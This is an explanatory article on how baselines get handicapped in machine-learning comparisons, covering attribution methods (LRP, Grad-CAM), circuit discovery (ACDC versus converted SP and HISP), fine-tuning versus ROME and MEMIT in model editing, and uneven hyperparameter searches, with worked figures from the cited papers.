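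The MNIST row shows why conservation should not be the only test. Ali and colleagues found that the sums of the naive scores on MNIST were almost anticorrelated with the model's output, which is about as badly as conservation can fail. Yet the naive version ranked the parts of the image nearly as well as the repaired one, because the ranking test uses only the order of the scores.

### A second repair, and a baseline its rivals improved

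Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, argued that holding the attention weights constant loses part of the explanation, because no relevance can reach the computation that produces those weights. Their rules send relevance through it. Where attention weights multiply token values, the rules split relevance equally between the two. At the softmax, which turns raw scores into weights that add up to 1, a bias term absorbs some relevance, because a softmax gives non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero. For layer normalization, Achtibat and colleagues kept Ali and colleagues' repair and showed that it follows from a general theory.

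Achtibat and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing input parts from most to least relevant, then from least to most, and taking the area between the two resulting curves. Random relevance scores get about zero. On ViT-B-16, a transformer that classifies images, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and Ali and colleagues' method, as published, scored 2.53. The published method uses the basic rule at linear layers, which gives noisy results in image transformers. Achtibat and colleagues also tested a version that used the γ-rule instead, which gives extra weight to positive contributions and which AttnLRP already used on this model. That version scored 6.06.

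The improved version of the older method closes (6.06 − 2.53) / (6.19 − 2.53), or 96%, of the gap, so nearly all of the apparent advantage on this model came from a rule that either method could use. The handicap again changed the ranking, since GAE scored 2.60, slightly above the older method as published and far below the improved version. Ali and colleagues had tested their method on text and graphs, so a user could not have learned from their paper to change the rule for image transformers.

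AttnLRP's lead on language models is more convincing. With LLaMa 2-7b, it scored 2.50 on film reviews against 1.72 for Ali and colleagues' method, and 10.93 against 7.85 on predicting the next word of Wikipedia text. Both methods used the basic rule at linear layers in these tests, so the difference comes from how they handle attention and other non-linear parts. On a question-answering test with Mixtral 8x7b, AttnLRP's top-scoring token was part of the answer in 96% of cases, compared with 50% for the older method. With Flan-T5-XL, it was 94% against 91%. The older method's repair was nearly good enough for a standard transformer but much worse on Mixtral, which has another softmax in the routing layers that choose which sub-networks process each token.

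Achtibat and colleagues left the two earlier LRP conversions out of the table because preliminary experiments had shown them to be numerically unstable. That is reasonable, but it leaves readers with no measurement of the instability.

### Which version counts as LRP now

There is still no settled way to convert LRP to transformers. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations, including Ali and colleagues', applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the MLP blocks, the feed-forward layers between them. Anyone who runs such code as an "LRP" baseline is using a partial conversion. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that all the earlier rules also miss positional encoding, which represents the order of the tokens, and therefore lose relevance that belongs to position. *Playing the network backward*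 (2026) describes two families in current use, one that holds the attention weights fixed and one that propagates through them. A table that lists a baseline only as "LRP" therefore doesn't tell the reader which version was run.

One way to take the decision away from the experimenter is to define rules for elementary operations, such as multiplication, instead of for layers. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) does this, so the same code runs on any architecture. Its rules cover 31,464 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and sound, which makes an implementation much less likely to silently skip a block. But coverage only means that a rule exists. Results can still depend heavily on which valid rule someone picks, as the image transformer result shows.

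Flexible rules can also favour the converted method. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) applied LRP to three models trained on gene activity in cells. The researchers chose the most faithful combination of rules for each architecture, using the same evaluation in which LRP then beat the other explanation methods. They ranked genes on independent sets of cells, which guards against fitting the choice to particular cells. But they still tried several versions of LRP on the evaluation where it came first, and a fair comparison would try a similar number of versions of each competing method.

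### How ACDC's rivals became circuit finders

Circuit discovery is the search for the part of a network that performs a particular task. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called ACDC. It treats a model as a graph, with components such as attention heads as nodes and the connections between them as edges. Starting at the output and working backward, ACDC tests each edge by replacing its activation with the one from a corrupted prompt, in which the task is absent. If this changes the output by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge. It measures the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they become more different.

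Few methods did this job in 2023, so Conmy and colleagues converted two that did something similar. Subnetwork Probing (SP), by Cao, Sanh and Rush, looks for a small part of a network that still holds enough information for a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read off linguistic properties. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP), by Michel, Levy and Neubig, ranks attention heads so that the least important can go. The conversion changed nearly every part of both:

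| | SP, original | SP, converted | HISP, original | HISP, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it masks | Weights | Activations | Outputs of attention heads | Queries, keys and values of heads, and MLP outputs |
| What replaces a masked part | Zeros | Activations from a corrupted prompt | Zeros | Activations from a corrupted prompt |
| Objective | Log-probability loss | KL divergence from the full model, or a task metric | The model's loss | KL divergence from the full model, or a task metric |
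| What was dropped | | The linear probe and the learning-rate schedule | | |

SP kept its penalty for large subnetworks. HISP kept its basic idea, which is to use gradients to estimate how much a component matters. In the converted version, the importance of a component C is

I = average over prompts of | (C(x) − C(x′)) · ∂F/∂C(x) |

where x is the normal prompt, x′ the corrupted one and F the objective. This approximates how much F would change if C(x′) replaced C(x). Conmy and colleagues point out that, apart from the absolute value, it is the same as attribution patching, a separate technique that Nanda had proposed. The converted HISP is arguably closer to attribution patching than to the pruning method whose name it carries.

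The unit of analysis was harder to convert. ACDC selects edges, while SP and HISP select nodes. Suppose the true circuit consists of heads A, B and C, with connections from A to B and from B to C. At best, a node method selects A, B and C. Conmy and colleagues then counted every edge between the selected nodes, which adds a false edge from A to C that tuning would not remove. They also scored all the methods on nodes, which they call fairer to HISP and SP.

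The test was whether each method could recover circuits that researchers had already found by hand. The score is the AUC for telling circuit parts from the rest. These results are for three tasks with corrupted activations. In the Docstring task, the model completes variable names in Python documentation. In Greater-Than, it continues a range of years, and in IOI, it works out who receives something in a sentence.

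| Task | Objective | ACDC, edges | HISP, edges | SP, edges | ACDC, nodes | HISP, nodes | SP, nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | KL | 0.982 | 0.805 | 0.937 | 0.950 | 0.881 | 0.928 |
| Greater-Than | KL | 0.853 | 0.693 | 0.806 | 0.890 | 0.642 | 0.827 |
| IOI | KL | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.823 | 0.880 | 0.668 | 0.842 |
| Docstring | Task metric | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.942 | 0.938 | 0.889 | 0.941 |
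| Greater-Than | Task metric | 0.461 | 0.706 | 0.812 | 0.766 | 0.631 | 0.811 |
| IOI | Task metric | 0.589 | 0.836 | 0.707 | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.797 |

With KL divergence, ACDC wins every comparison. With the task metric, SP wins all three on nodes, and ACDC wins only Docstring on edges. KL divergence doesn't seem to have handicapped the older methods, since SP and HISP score about the same under both objectives in most rows. The results change mainly because ACDC does badly with the task metric. If each method gets whichever objective suits it best, ACDC still comes first on all three tasks, on both edges and nodes, though its lead over HISP on IOI edges shrinks from 0.080 to 0.033.

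Scoring on nodes instead of edges doesn't consistently help the older methods either. ACDC's lead over SP shrinks on Docstring and IOI but grows on Greater-Than, and HISP does worse on nodes than on edges in two of the three tasks.

One of the adaptations clearly helped SP. When Conmy and colleagues replaced masked parts with zeros, as SP originally did, its edge scores with KL divergence fell to 0.428 on Docstring, 0.163 on Greater-Than and 0.486 on IOI. Leaving SP's masking unchanged would have handicapped it severely. HISP's scores with the task metric are identical to three decimals under both kinds of replacement, on all five tasks with published scores. Since the two formulas differ, both tables may report the same set of runs, and we can't tell from these scores whether the change mattered for HISP.

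Conmy and colleagues write in their appendix that the results "paint a mixed picture" of whether ACDC or SP is better. They prefer KL divergence because the task metrics can be over-optimised, so that a recovered "circuit" does the task more strongly than the whole model. They also warn that all the methods are sensitive to hyperparameters and that the hand-made circuits probably contain superfluous edges and lack important ones. In the main text, they more confidently call ACDC the optimal algorithm overall, partly because it won on a small artificial model that reverses lists. However, ACDC's edge score for that task in the appendix is 0.200, while HISP's is 0.577. ACDC did recover the circuit perfectly when zeros replaced the activations.

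The largest remaining doubt is about gradient methods that select edges directly, since the converted HISP could only select nodes. Conmy himself later co-wrote a paper on one such method with Syed and Rager, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. *RelP* (2025) applies the repaired LRP rules to attribution patching and reports more faithful results with similar compute. The weakness that Ali and colleagues found in raw gradients may therefore have hurt the converted HISP's results too, although nobody has re-run the 2023 comparison with only that changed.

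### Attribution methods at different layers

Two methods can run on the same network and still explain different amounts of it. Grad-CAM, a popular way to highlight the regions behind an image classifier's decision, normally works on the last convolutional layer, so it only has to explain the layers from there to the output. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input normally work on the pixels, so they have to explain the whole network. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, noticed that researchers were comparing the two kinds of method without accounting for this difference.

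They cut each network in two, treated the lower part as preprocessing, and applied every method only to the upper part. By moving the cut, they could test each method at the pixels, at a middle layer and at the last convolution layer. The test images were 2 × 2 grids of photographs from different classes, and the network classified each photograph with at least 99% confidence. A method's score was the share of its positive attribution that fell on the correct photograph. Spreading attribution evenly gives 0.25, and a perfect score is 1.

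Most of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over the gradient methods came from the layer at which each was applied. At the usual layers, Grad-CAM did much better. The gradient methods, applied to the pixels, put their positive attribution almost as often outside the correct photograph as inside it. At the last convolution layer, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did very poorly when it was applied at an early layer.

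The order even reversed in a stricter test. Rao and colleagues rewired the network so that each photograph had its own classifier, which the other photographs couldn't influence, and put photographs of the same class in two corners. Because Grad-CAM averages gradients over the whole image, it highlighted both corners, although only one could have affected the output. The two gradient methods were nearly perfect at every layer.

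In an extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), the same researchers found similar trends in seven convolutional networks. They added LRP, which scored well at every layer and beat all the other methods, but only with suitable rules. With γ at 0.01 or below, it localised poorly, especially at the pixels. They note that LRP can give very different explanations for two networks that compute the same function but implement it differently. Before running LRP, they had to decide how to handle batch normalization layers, and merged them into neighbouring layers. Even converting a method from one convolutional network to another involves such choices.

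Whether the old comparisons handicapped the gradient methods depends on what the user wants. A user who wants a coarse map of the important region can run Gradient × Input at the last layer, so its pixel-level score understates what it can do. But the last layer can't provide pixel-level detail, so Grad-CAM's usual score is misleading for users who need it. Comparing every method at a single shared layer would replace one bias with another, because it would move some methods out of their native setting. Rao and colleagues avoided this by reporting results at several layers.

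### Checking the conversion at home first

For any converted baseline, a reader can check whether the experimenters first showed that their version reproduces the method's published result in its original setting. If a converted version of SP can't match the published probing scores on the original task, its poor score on circuits is weak evidence against SP.

For methods that need many changes, the check works best in steps. An experimenter would first run the new code with all the original choices and confirm the published score, then introduce the changes one at a time. Conmy and colleagues did something close to the second step on their own tasks, varying the objective and the replacement activations, so the effects of those two changes are visible. They tested the converted methods on circuits, not on the probing and pruning tasks that SP and HISP were built for, and they reported no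 separate effect for dropping the learning-rate schedule. Some changes can't be checked this way, such as removing SP's probe, which leaves no probing score to reproduce.

A converted method can fail to reproduce the published score because the conversion is bad or because the published score was too high, as often happens when inventors test their own method. Running the inventors' original code alongside the converted version separates the two cases, because if the published score was inflated, the original code won't reproduce it either.

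Passing the native-setting check isn't enough either. Ali and colleagues' method could have reproduced its published results on text and still scored 2.53 on the image transformer, where it scored 6.06 with a different rule. The check catches programming errors and damaging changes, but it doesn't show which choices suit the new network. Finding those takes some tuning in the new setting, with as much effort as the new method received.

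The check is most useful the first time someone converts a method, because later papers tend to copy the conversion. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) compared its circuit finder with SP and HISP, using the ACDC paper's setup for both.

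## Changing the training procedure: fine-tuning as a baseline for model editing

Model editing means changing a particular fact that a language model has learned, such as who runs a company, without changing its other knowledge. Fine-tuning works on any language model, so researchers can use it as a baseline without converting it, but in work on model editing they have often changed how it trains. For years, specialised editing methods beat fine-tuning. In two later re-runs, researchers found that much of its poor record came from how people had run it.

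### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). To find where GPT-2 XL stores facts, they added noise to the tokens that name a subject, which made the model lose the answer, and then restored single activations. Activations in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, did much to bring the answer back, mainly through the MLP blocks. ROME edits a weight matrix W in one of these blocks. It treats W as a memory that returns a "value" vector when multiplied by a "key" vector:

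1. It computes a key k for the subject by averaging activations over short texts that end with the subject's name.
2. It uses gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model give the new answer.
3. It changes W so that k now returns v:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying both sides by k gives W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v. The matrix C summarises how keys vary across Wikipedia text, and including it keeps changes to other stored facts small.

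*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts into a model at once. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J) and solves a least-squares problem in each to balance the new facts against the old ones.

Researchers score an edit on efficacy (the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit), generalization (it still does so when the prompt is reworded or preceded by other text) and locality (unrelated facts stay the same). The edit score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low score on any one of them makes the edit score low. The usual data sets are ZsRE, which contains factual questions, and CounterFact, which contains false statements such as "TextEdit, a product of Nintendo".

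### One layer, and a limit on each weight

In the ROME paper, the fine-tuning baseline could change only one matrix in one layer. A second version, FT+L, also kept every weight within a small distance of its original value, an idea from *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (2020). These are the results for single edits to GPT-J on CounterFact:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Edit score |
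|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| FT+L | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

The limit protects other facts, but it can also stop the weights from moving far enough for the new fact to hold in other wordings. It sets where the method falls on the trade-off between generalization and locality. The two versions also used different layers, so the limit doesn't explain the whole difference between them. Still, FT+L has by far the better edit score, so the limit is hard to call a handicap here, except for a user who cares mostly about rewordings.

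Meng and colleagues regarded the restriction to one layer as an advantage for the baseline. A single layer has limited capacity, and *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* found that results got worse as the number of facts grew. But *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (Gangadhar and Stratos, 2024) gives their view some support. With 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, fine-tuning only layer 21 gave an edit score of 60.5, compared with 52.8 for all layers.

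Which layers are fine-tuned seems to matter more than how many. Layer 21 had worked best for single edits, and the MEMIT paper reused it for 10,000 edits. With better training data, Gangadhar and Stratos scored 86.5 by fine-tuning all layers and 91.1 by fine-tuning layers 3 to 5, which MEMIT also edits. Their all-layer runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, so the difference in scores may not be due only to the choice of layers.

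### Which tokens the loss covers

The loss is the quantity that training is meant to reduce. If the new answer is "John Creasey", the loss in ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to predict each token of the name from the prompt and the tokens before it. FT-L, the version of constrained fine-tuning that many later papers use, has a different loss, though descriptions of it differ. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as training only on the answer's last token, while *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) describes it as raising the probability of all the answer's tokens at a single position. Under either description, the model doesn't learn to write the answer one token after another.

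The formula in the ROME paper covers the whole answer, so readers would expect ordinary fine-tuning. Later researchers often relied on existing code. For example, *Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models* (2024) used the ROME team's re-implementation of constrained fine-tuning because the method's inventors had published no code.

A corrected version called FT-M computes the loss on the whole answer but not on the prompt. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) credits it to a suggestion by Damien de Mijolla. When Yang and colleagues had edited models write out their answers, FT-L got at most 0.6% of edits right on any model or data set, while FT-M got between 41% and 100%. FT-L also limits weight changes, which may explain part of the difference.

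A loss can also cover too many tokens. Gangadhar and Stratos's simplest baseline trained on the entire sentence, so some of the weight changes only made the model better at predicting the prompt. Leaving the prompt out of the loss raised the edit score on ZsRE from 44.8 to 58.3, already above MEMIT's 50.8. On CounterFact, the score rose only from 52.8 to 54.3.

ROME and MEMIT also had an advantage over fine-tuning in their training text. Both optimise for the new answer with random text before the prompt, so that the edit holds in different contexts. The formula for the ROME paper's fine-tuning baseline uses only the bare prompt. Without these prefixes, ROME's score fell from 89.2 to 86.1. In Gangadhar and Stratos's tests, adding them to fine-tuning raised its generalization score on CounterFact from 62.1 to 92.5.

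### Fine-tuning with better training data

Gangadhar and Stratos's final recipe left the prompt out of the loss and, for each edit, added 15 prefixed versions and 20 random facts that the model was supposed to keep. For single edits, they used 15 similar facts instead of the random ones. The table compares the recipe's edit scores with those of the constrained baselines from the ROME and MEMIT papers.

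| Test | Original fine-tuning | Re-run | Specialised editor | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 edits together, GPT-J, CounterFact | 67.6 | 86.5 | MEMIT, 85.8 | 104% |
| 10,000 edits together, GPT-J, ZsRE | 42.1 | 62.0 | MEMIT, 50.8 | 229% |
| Single edits, GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 66.9 | 83.1 | ROME, 89.2 | 73% |
| Single edits, GPT-2 XL, ZsRE | 40.1 | 51.4 | ROME, 47.9 | 145% |

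These shares overstate the handicap, because the recipe uses random facts as examples of what to leave alone, and MEMIT doesn't. On CounterFact, the all-layer version scored 63.7 without these facts, below the original baseline. The version restricted to layers 3 to 5 scored 77.8 without them. This closes 56% of the gap, which is probably the fairer estimate of the handicap. On ZsRE, fine-tuning beat MEMIT even without the random facts.

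A real user could supply such facts too, although they probably wouldn't match the test's format so closely. MEMIT also uses extra information, namely which words in the prompt name the subject and statistics from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

The edit score also does not measure damage to the model's writing. On a fluency measure that falls when text becomes repetitive, the unedited GPT-J scored 622, MEMIT 620 and the re-run 352. Adding ordinary Wikipedia text to the training raised fluency to 609 and lowered the edit score only to 84.8, so fine-tuning still closed about 95% of the gap on CounterFact. The fine-tuned model's text remained less consistent with the new facts than MEMIT's.

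The original baseline used much less computing time than the re-run, which took 2 to 2.5 hours on eight GPUs. In the MEMIT paper, 10,000 edits took 29 minutes with fine-tuning and 7.4 hours with MEMIT.

### One fact after another, or shuffled batches

Yang and colleagues found a further change in the code for fine-tuning baselines. Ordinary fine-tuning shuffles the training examples, goes through all of them several times and averages each update over a small batch. The editing code instead trained on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved on to the next without returning to earlier ones. They call this "depth-first" training and the ordinary procedure "breadth-first".

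Depth-first training lets later edits overwrite earlier ones, since they change the same weights and training never returns to the earlier facts. Updates based on a single fact are also erratic, which can damage unrelated abilities.

A test of this overwriting used FT-M to train Llama-3-8B on 1,000 ZsRE facts, split into five groups. After depth-first training, the model answered correctly on 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first. After five shuffled passes, it answered correctly on 97% to 99% of every group. Both runs used a batch size of one, so the order of training explains the difference.

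This criticism doesn't apply to every fine-tuning baseline. The MEMIT paper optimised its fine-tuning baseline on all the edits together but applied ROME to the facts one after another. Fine-tuning beat ROME by 67.6 to 50.3 on CounterFact, and Meng and colleagues suggested that applying the objective only once had helped fine-tuning.

Yang and colleagues then added small batches and a better choice of layer to make LocFT-BF. They never put the depth-first baseline in the same table as the specialised editors, which include the recent RLEdit and UltraEdit, but their separate results for 1,000 ZsRE edits to Qwen2.5-7B allow a rough comparison. Reliability is the percentage of edits that the model reproduces when it writes freely. Capability is its average score on five general tests, which was 58.5 before editing.

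| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M, depth-first | 58.7 | 34.6 | 25.4 |
| FT-M, breadth-first, one fact per update | 99.8 | 77.6 | 34.3 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.2 | 83.4 | 59.3 |
| RLEdit | 37.3 | 24.9 | 60.6 |
| UltraEdit | 44.1 | 19.0 | 60.9 |

Even depth-first fine-tuning taught the model more of the new facts than either specialised editor, but it badly damaged the model's other capabilities. Shuffling alone closed 25% of the capability gap to UltraEdit, and the full recipe closed 96%. On Mistral-7B, shuffling without batches slightly lowered capability on ZsRE, so changing the training order mainly helps the model retain the edits.

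In the main comparison, with 3,000 edits, LocFT-BF had the highest reliability in all nine combinations of three models and three data sets, beating the runner-up by an average of 33.72 points. It had the best generalization in six. On CounterFact, it generalized worse than MEMIT on two of the three models, but better on both once it was trained with the same kind of prefixes as MEMIT.

Those margins may partly reflect a handicap on the specialised editors. Yang and colleagues tested 160 combinations of layer and module for fine-tuning on Llama, but for the specialised editors they tuned only the batch size and otherwise kept the official settings. They also added an end-of-text token to every target answer, which previous editing code had left out. On the same ZsRE data, AlphaEdit, a relative of MEMIT, had a reliability of 64.5 with Llama and 2.7 with Qwen. The low score on Qwen could reflect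 a real weakness in AlphaEdit, or official settings that don't suit Qwen.

### When edits have to be immediate

ROME was designed to edit one fact at a time, as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge. With only one fact there is nothing to shuffle, so the lack of batches is a real constraint. ROME also did best in this setting, keeping a 6.1-point lead over the re-run on CounterFact. The re-run was faster, though, taking about 1.4 seconds per edit compared with about 2 for ROME.

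Fine-tuning is harder to apply when edits arrive one after another. Yang and colleagues suggest either adding each new fact to the stored edits and fine-tuning again on all of them, or collecting requests into small batches. They call both options feasible, but the first becomes slow as edits accumulate. Their method took 0.27 seconds per edit for 3,000 ZsRE facts on Llama, or under 14 minutes in total. If training time is proportional to the number of facts, retraining after every one of the 3,000 edits would take about two weeks.

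So depth-first training is a handicap if the user can wait for a batch of edits. It is much closer to a real constraint if every edit has to work immediately, and it is a real constraint if the user can't keep the earlier edits, for example for privacy reasons.

Sequential editing hurts the specialised methods as well. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), ROME's reliability on Llama-2-13B fell from 57.41 for single edits to 0.46 for sequential ones, and MEMIT's fell from 32.59 to zero. AlphaEdit's fell less, from 37.66 to 28.05. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) gave MEMIT one fact at a time, although it was designed to insert many at once. But *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier editors degraded a model more when they inserted ten facts per step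 than when they inserted one.

Some recent evidence still favours specialised editing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. With side effects held roughly equal, constrained fine-tuning and a version of MEMIT both had an efficacy of 0.60 on one data set, but MEMIT generalised better, at 0.36 against 0.21. On CounterFact, constrained fine-tuning reached an efficacy of 0.99 but a generalisation of only 0.28. Prefixes had greatly improved generalisation for fine-tuning on GPT-J, so a comparison that used them with both methods would be more informative.

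### Which version papers ran in 2026

Practice has changed unevenly since the re-runs. *KLOD* (2026) cites both re-runs, argues that fine-tuning is more than a weak baseline, and builds its own editor on it. *LOKI* (2026) computes the loss on the answer but still restricts fine-tuning to one layer. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), the baseline trains a new LoRA module for each edit and merges it into the model before the next edit. This baseline degraded rapidly over 6,000 edits. The result is useful evidence about strictly sequential editing, but not about fine-tuning with stored edits.

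*FABLE* (2026) introduced UnFine, a benchmark for editing longer passages, and used FT-L as its only fine-tuning baseline, alongside UnKE, an editor designed for such passages. Six months later, *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) included ordinary LoRA fine-tuning in its tests on UnFine data. On the part of the data derived from UnKE's own benchmark, LoRA beat UnKE on all seven sets of questions with both models. On the first set, LoRA scored 49.8 and UnKE 19.9 with Qwen2.5, and LoRA scored 59.1 and UnKE 25.4 with Llama 3.1.

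## Retuning: unequal searches for good settings

Yang and colleagues searched much harder for good fine-tuning settings than for good settings of the specialised editors. Unequal searches arise easily, because inventors run a new method many times while developing it but may run each baseline only a few times. The extra attempts raise the new method's score even when it is no better than the baseline.

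### Why a larger search gives a higher score

Suppose two methods are equally good, so that a randomly chosen configuration of either one gives a score from the same normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A researcher who tries n configurations and reports the best gets, on average,

E[best of n] = μ + eₙ · σ

where eₙ is the expected largest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. This table gives eₙ for several search sizes, and the resulting gain when σ is 2 points:

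| Configurations tried | eₙ | Expected gain over the mean, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 |

Trying 100 configurations of a new method and three of the baseline would produce an average reported lead of (2.51 − 0.85) × 2, or about 3.3 points, even if the new method were no better. The first few extra trials help the most, so seven more for the baseline would close about 42% of that gap.

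The meaning of such a lead depends on why the scores vary. If some configurations are better than others, the higher score is real, and the baseline would catch up if someone searched as hard for its settings. If the scores vary because of random starting weights or a small test set, the winning score is partly luck and will probably fall when someone repeats the run. Researchers can avoid some of this inflation by choosing the configuration on separate validation data, but that doesn't make up for giving the baseline only three trials.

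### Estimating the best score for a given budget

A single best score doesn't tell the reader how much searching it took. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best validation score for every budget up to the number of trials actually run. If a random search has produced N scores, the estimate for a budget of n trials is

Ê[best of n] = Σᵥ v · (P̂(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P̂(V < v)ⁿ)

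The sum runs over the observed scores v, and P̂(V ≤ v) is the share of the N scores that are at most v. The bracketed term is the probability that the best of n draws is v, which happens when all n draws are at most v and at least one equals v.

For example, suppose four trials scored 60, 62, 64 and 70. For a budget of one trial, the estimate is the mean, 64. For a budget of two, the four scores have probabilities of 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16 of being the best, so the estimate is 66. The researcher can draw the whole curve without training any more models. The formula assumes random search, so it doesn't apply to settings adjusted by hand after looking at earlier results.

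Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimator is biased and tends to give estimates that are too low. The formula can count the same trial twice, so a "pair" in the example can be 60 and 60. Averaging the best score over the six pairs of different trials gives an unbiased estimate of 66.7.

Dodge and colleagues found that the number of tuning trials can determine which method scores higher. They ran 50 trials each of logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) and a convolutional network on a film-review task. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with up to about ten trials, and the network had the higher one with more. The best scores were 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network.

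Dodge and colleagues also re-examined a published comparison on SciTail, a data set for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The simplest baseline was expected to match its published score after two random trials, while the paper's new method needed 20. With large budgets, all four methods scored substantially higher than the paper had reported, and the ranking changed with the budget. The paper didn't describe its search, so Dodge and colleagues had to choose the ranges of settings themselves, and the trial counts are only a rough guide to how much its researchers had tuned each method. Readers can rarely get a better estimate, because only 10% of the 50 conference papers that Dodge and colleagues checked gave the number of trials.

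### Why equal numbers of trials can still be unfair

Leech and colleagues advise tuning every method a "similar amount", but giving each method the same number of trials favours those with few settings. Suppose method A has one hyperparameter, and a fifth of its range works well. Method B has two, and a fifth of each range works well, so 4% of the combinations are good. Ten random trials have an 89% chance of finding a good setting for A but a 34% chance for B. B would need about 55 trials to have the same chance as A.

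Trials also differ in how long they take. In the film-review experiment, an average run took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the convolutional network, so ten runs of the network took as long as 250 runs of logistic regression. Counting time instead of trials corrects for this, but not for prior knowledge. People who have used a method for years know which ranges of settings are worth searching, which can give an old baseline an advantage over a new method. Dodge and colleagues conclude there may be no simple way to make such a comparison fair.

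A more practical aim is to search until further trials hardly improve any method's score. If the best value found is at the edge of the search range, the experimenter should also extend the range, since a better value may lie outside it.

### Copying settings from another experiment

Experimenters can avoid a search by using the settings that a baseline's inventors published, but this can still be unfair to the baseline because the inventors chose those settings for their own model and data. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, measured how much copied settings can hurt results with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with various learning rates and values of β, which sets the balance between fitting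 the preferences and staying close to the starting model.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, which means the better model would win about 84.5% of direct comparisons. DPO's gain over the starting model was only 176 points, and the worst settings left the model worse than before DPO.

To measure the cost of copying, Mahadik and colleagues used a regret score that is 0 if the copied setting is the best of the nine they compared and 1 if it is the worst. The setting that was best for the 1.7-billion model had a regret of 1.00 on the 4-billion model. Copying a setting from one preference data set to another, with the model unchanged, gave these results:

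| Model size, in billions of parameters | Regret after copying to the second data set |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00 |
| 1.7 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 |

An experimenter could therefore cite a respectable source for a baseline's settings and still run it with the worst of the nine. Regret doesn't show how many points the baseline would lose, though. Mahadik and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, so part of the ordering may be noise.

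Tuning need not take a great deal of compute. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the configuration that led after about 30% of training was also the best at the end. But even a thorough search can leave a baseline handicapped if it optimises the wrong score. Choosing the configuration with the lowest validation loss, a natural default, gave an average regret of between 0.50 and 0.62, depending on which benchmarks were included.

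### One learning rate for every method: LoRA variants

Giving every method identical settings can be unfair too, because methods may do best at different values. This problem has recurred in comparisons of variants of LoRA, a method that trains only small added matrices. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) checked 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 presented results under a fixed learning rate. Only one paper considered learning rate, batch size and the size of the added matrices (the rank) together.

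They then retuned ordinary LoRA and nine variants. One of these, PiSSA, starts the added matrices from the main components of the model's own weights instead of from zero and random values. These are the average accuracies over three runs on mathematics problems, for Gemma-3-1B with a batch size of 64 and a rank of 128:

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12 | 13.67 | 4.55 |
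| 0.00011 | 15.65 | 19.52 | 3.87 |
| 0.0002 | 17.54 | 20.68 | 3.14 |
| 0.00063 | 20.46 | 19.11 | −1.35 |
| 0.0011 | 19.83 | 15.53 | −4.30 |
| Best for each method | 20.46 | 20.68 | 0.22 |

A paper that used a learning rate of 0.00002 for both methods would report a clear win for PiSSA, and one that used 0.0011 would report an equally clear win for LoRA. When each method uses its own best learning rate, the difference between them is smaller than the variation between runs.

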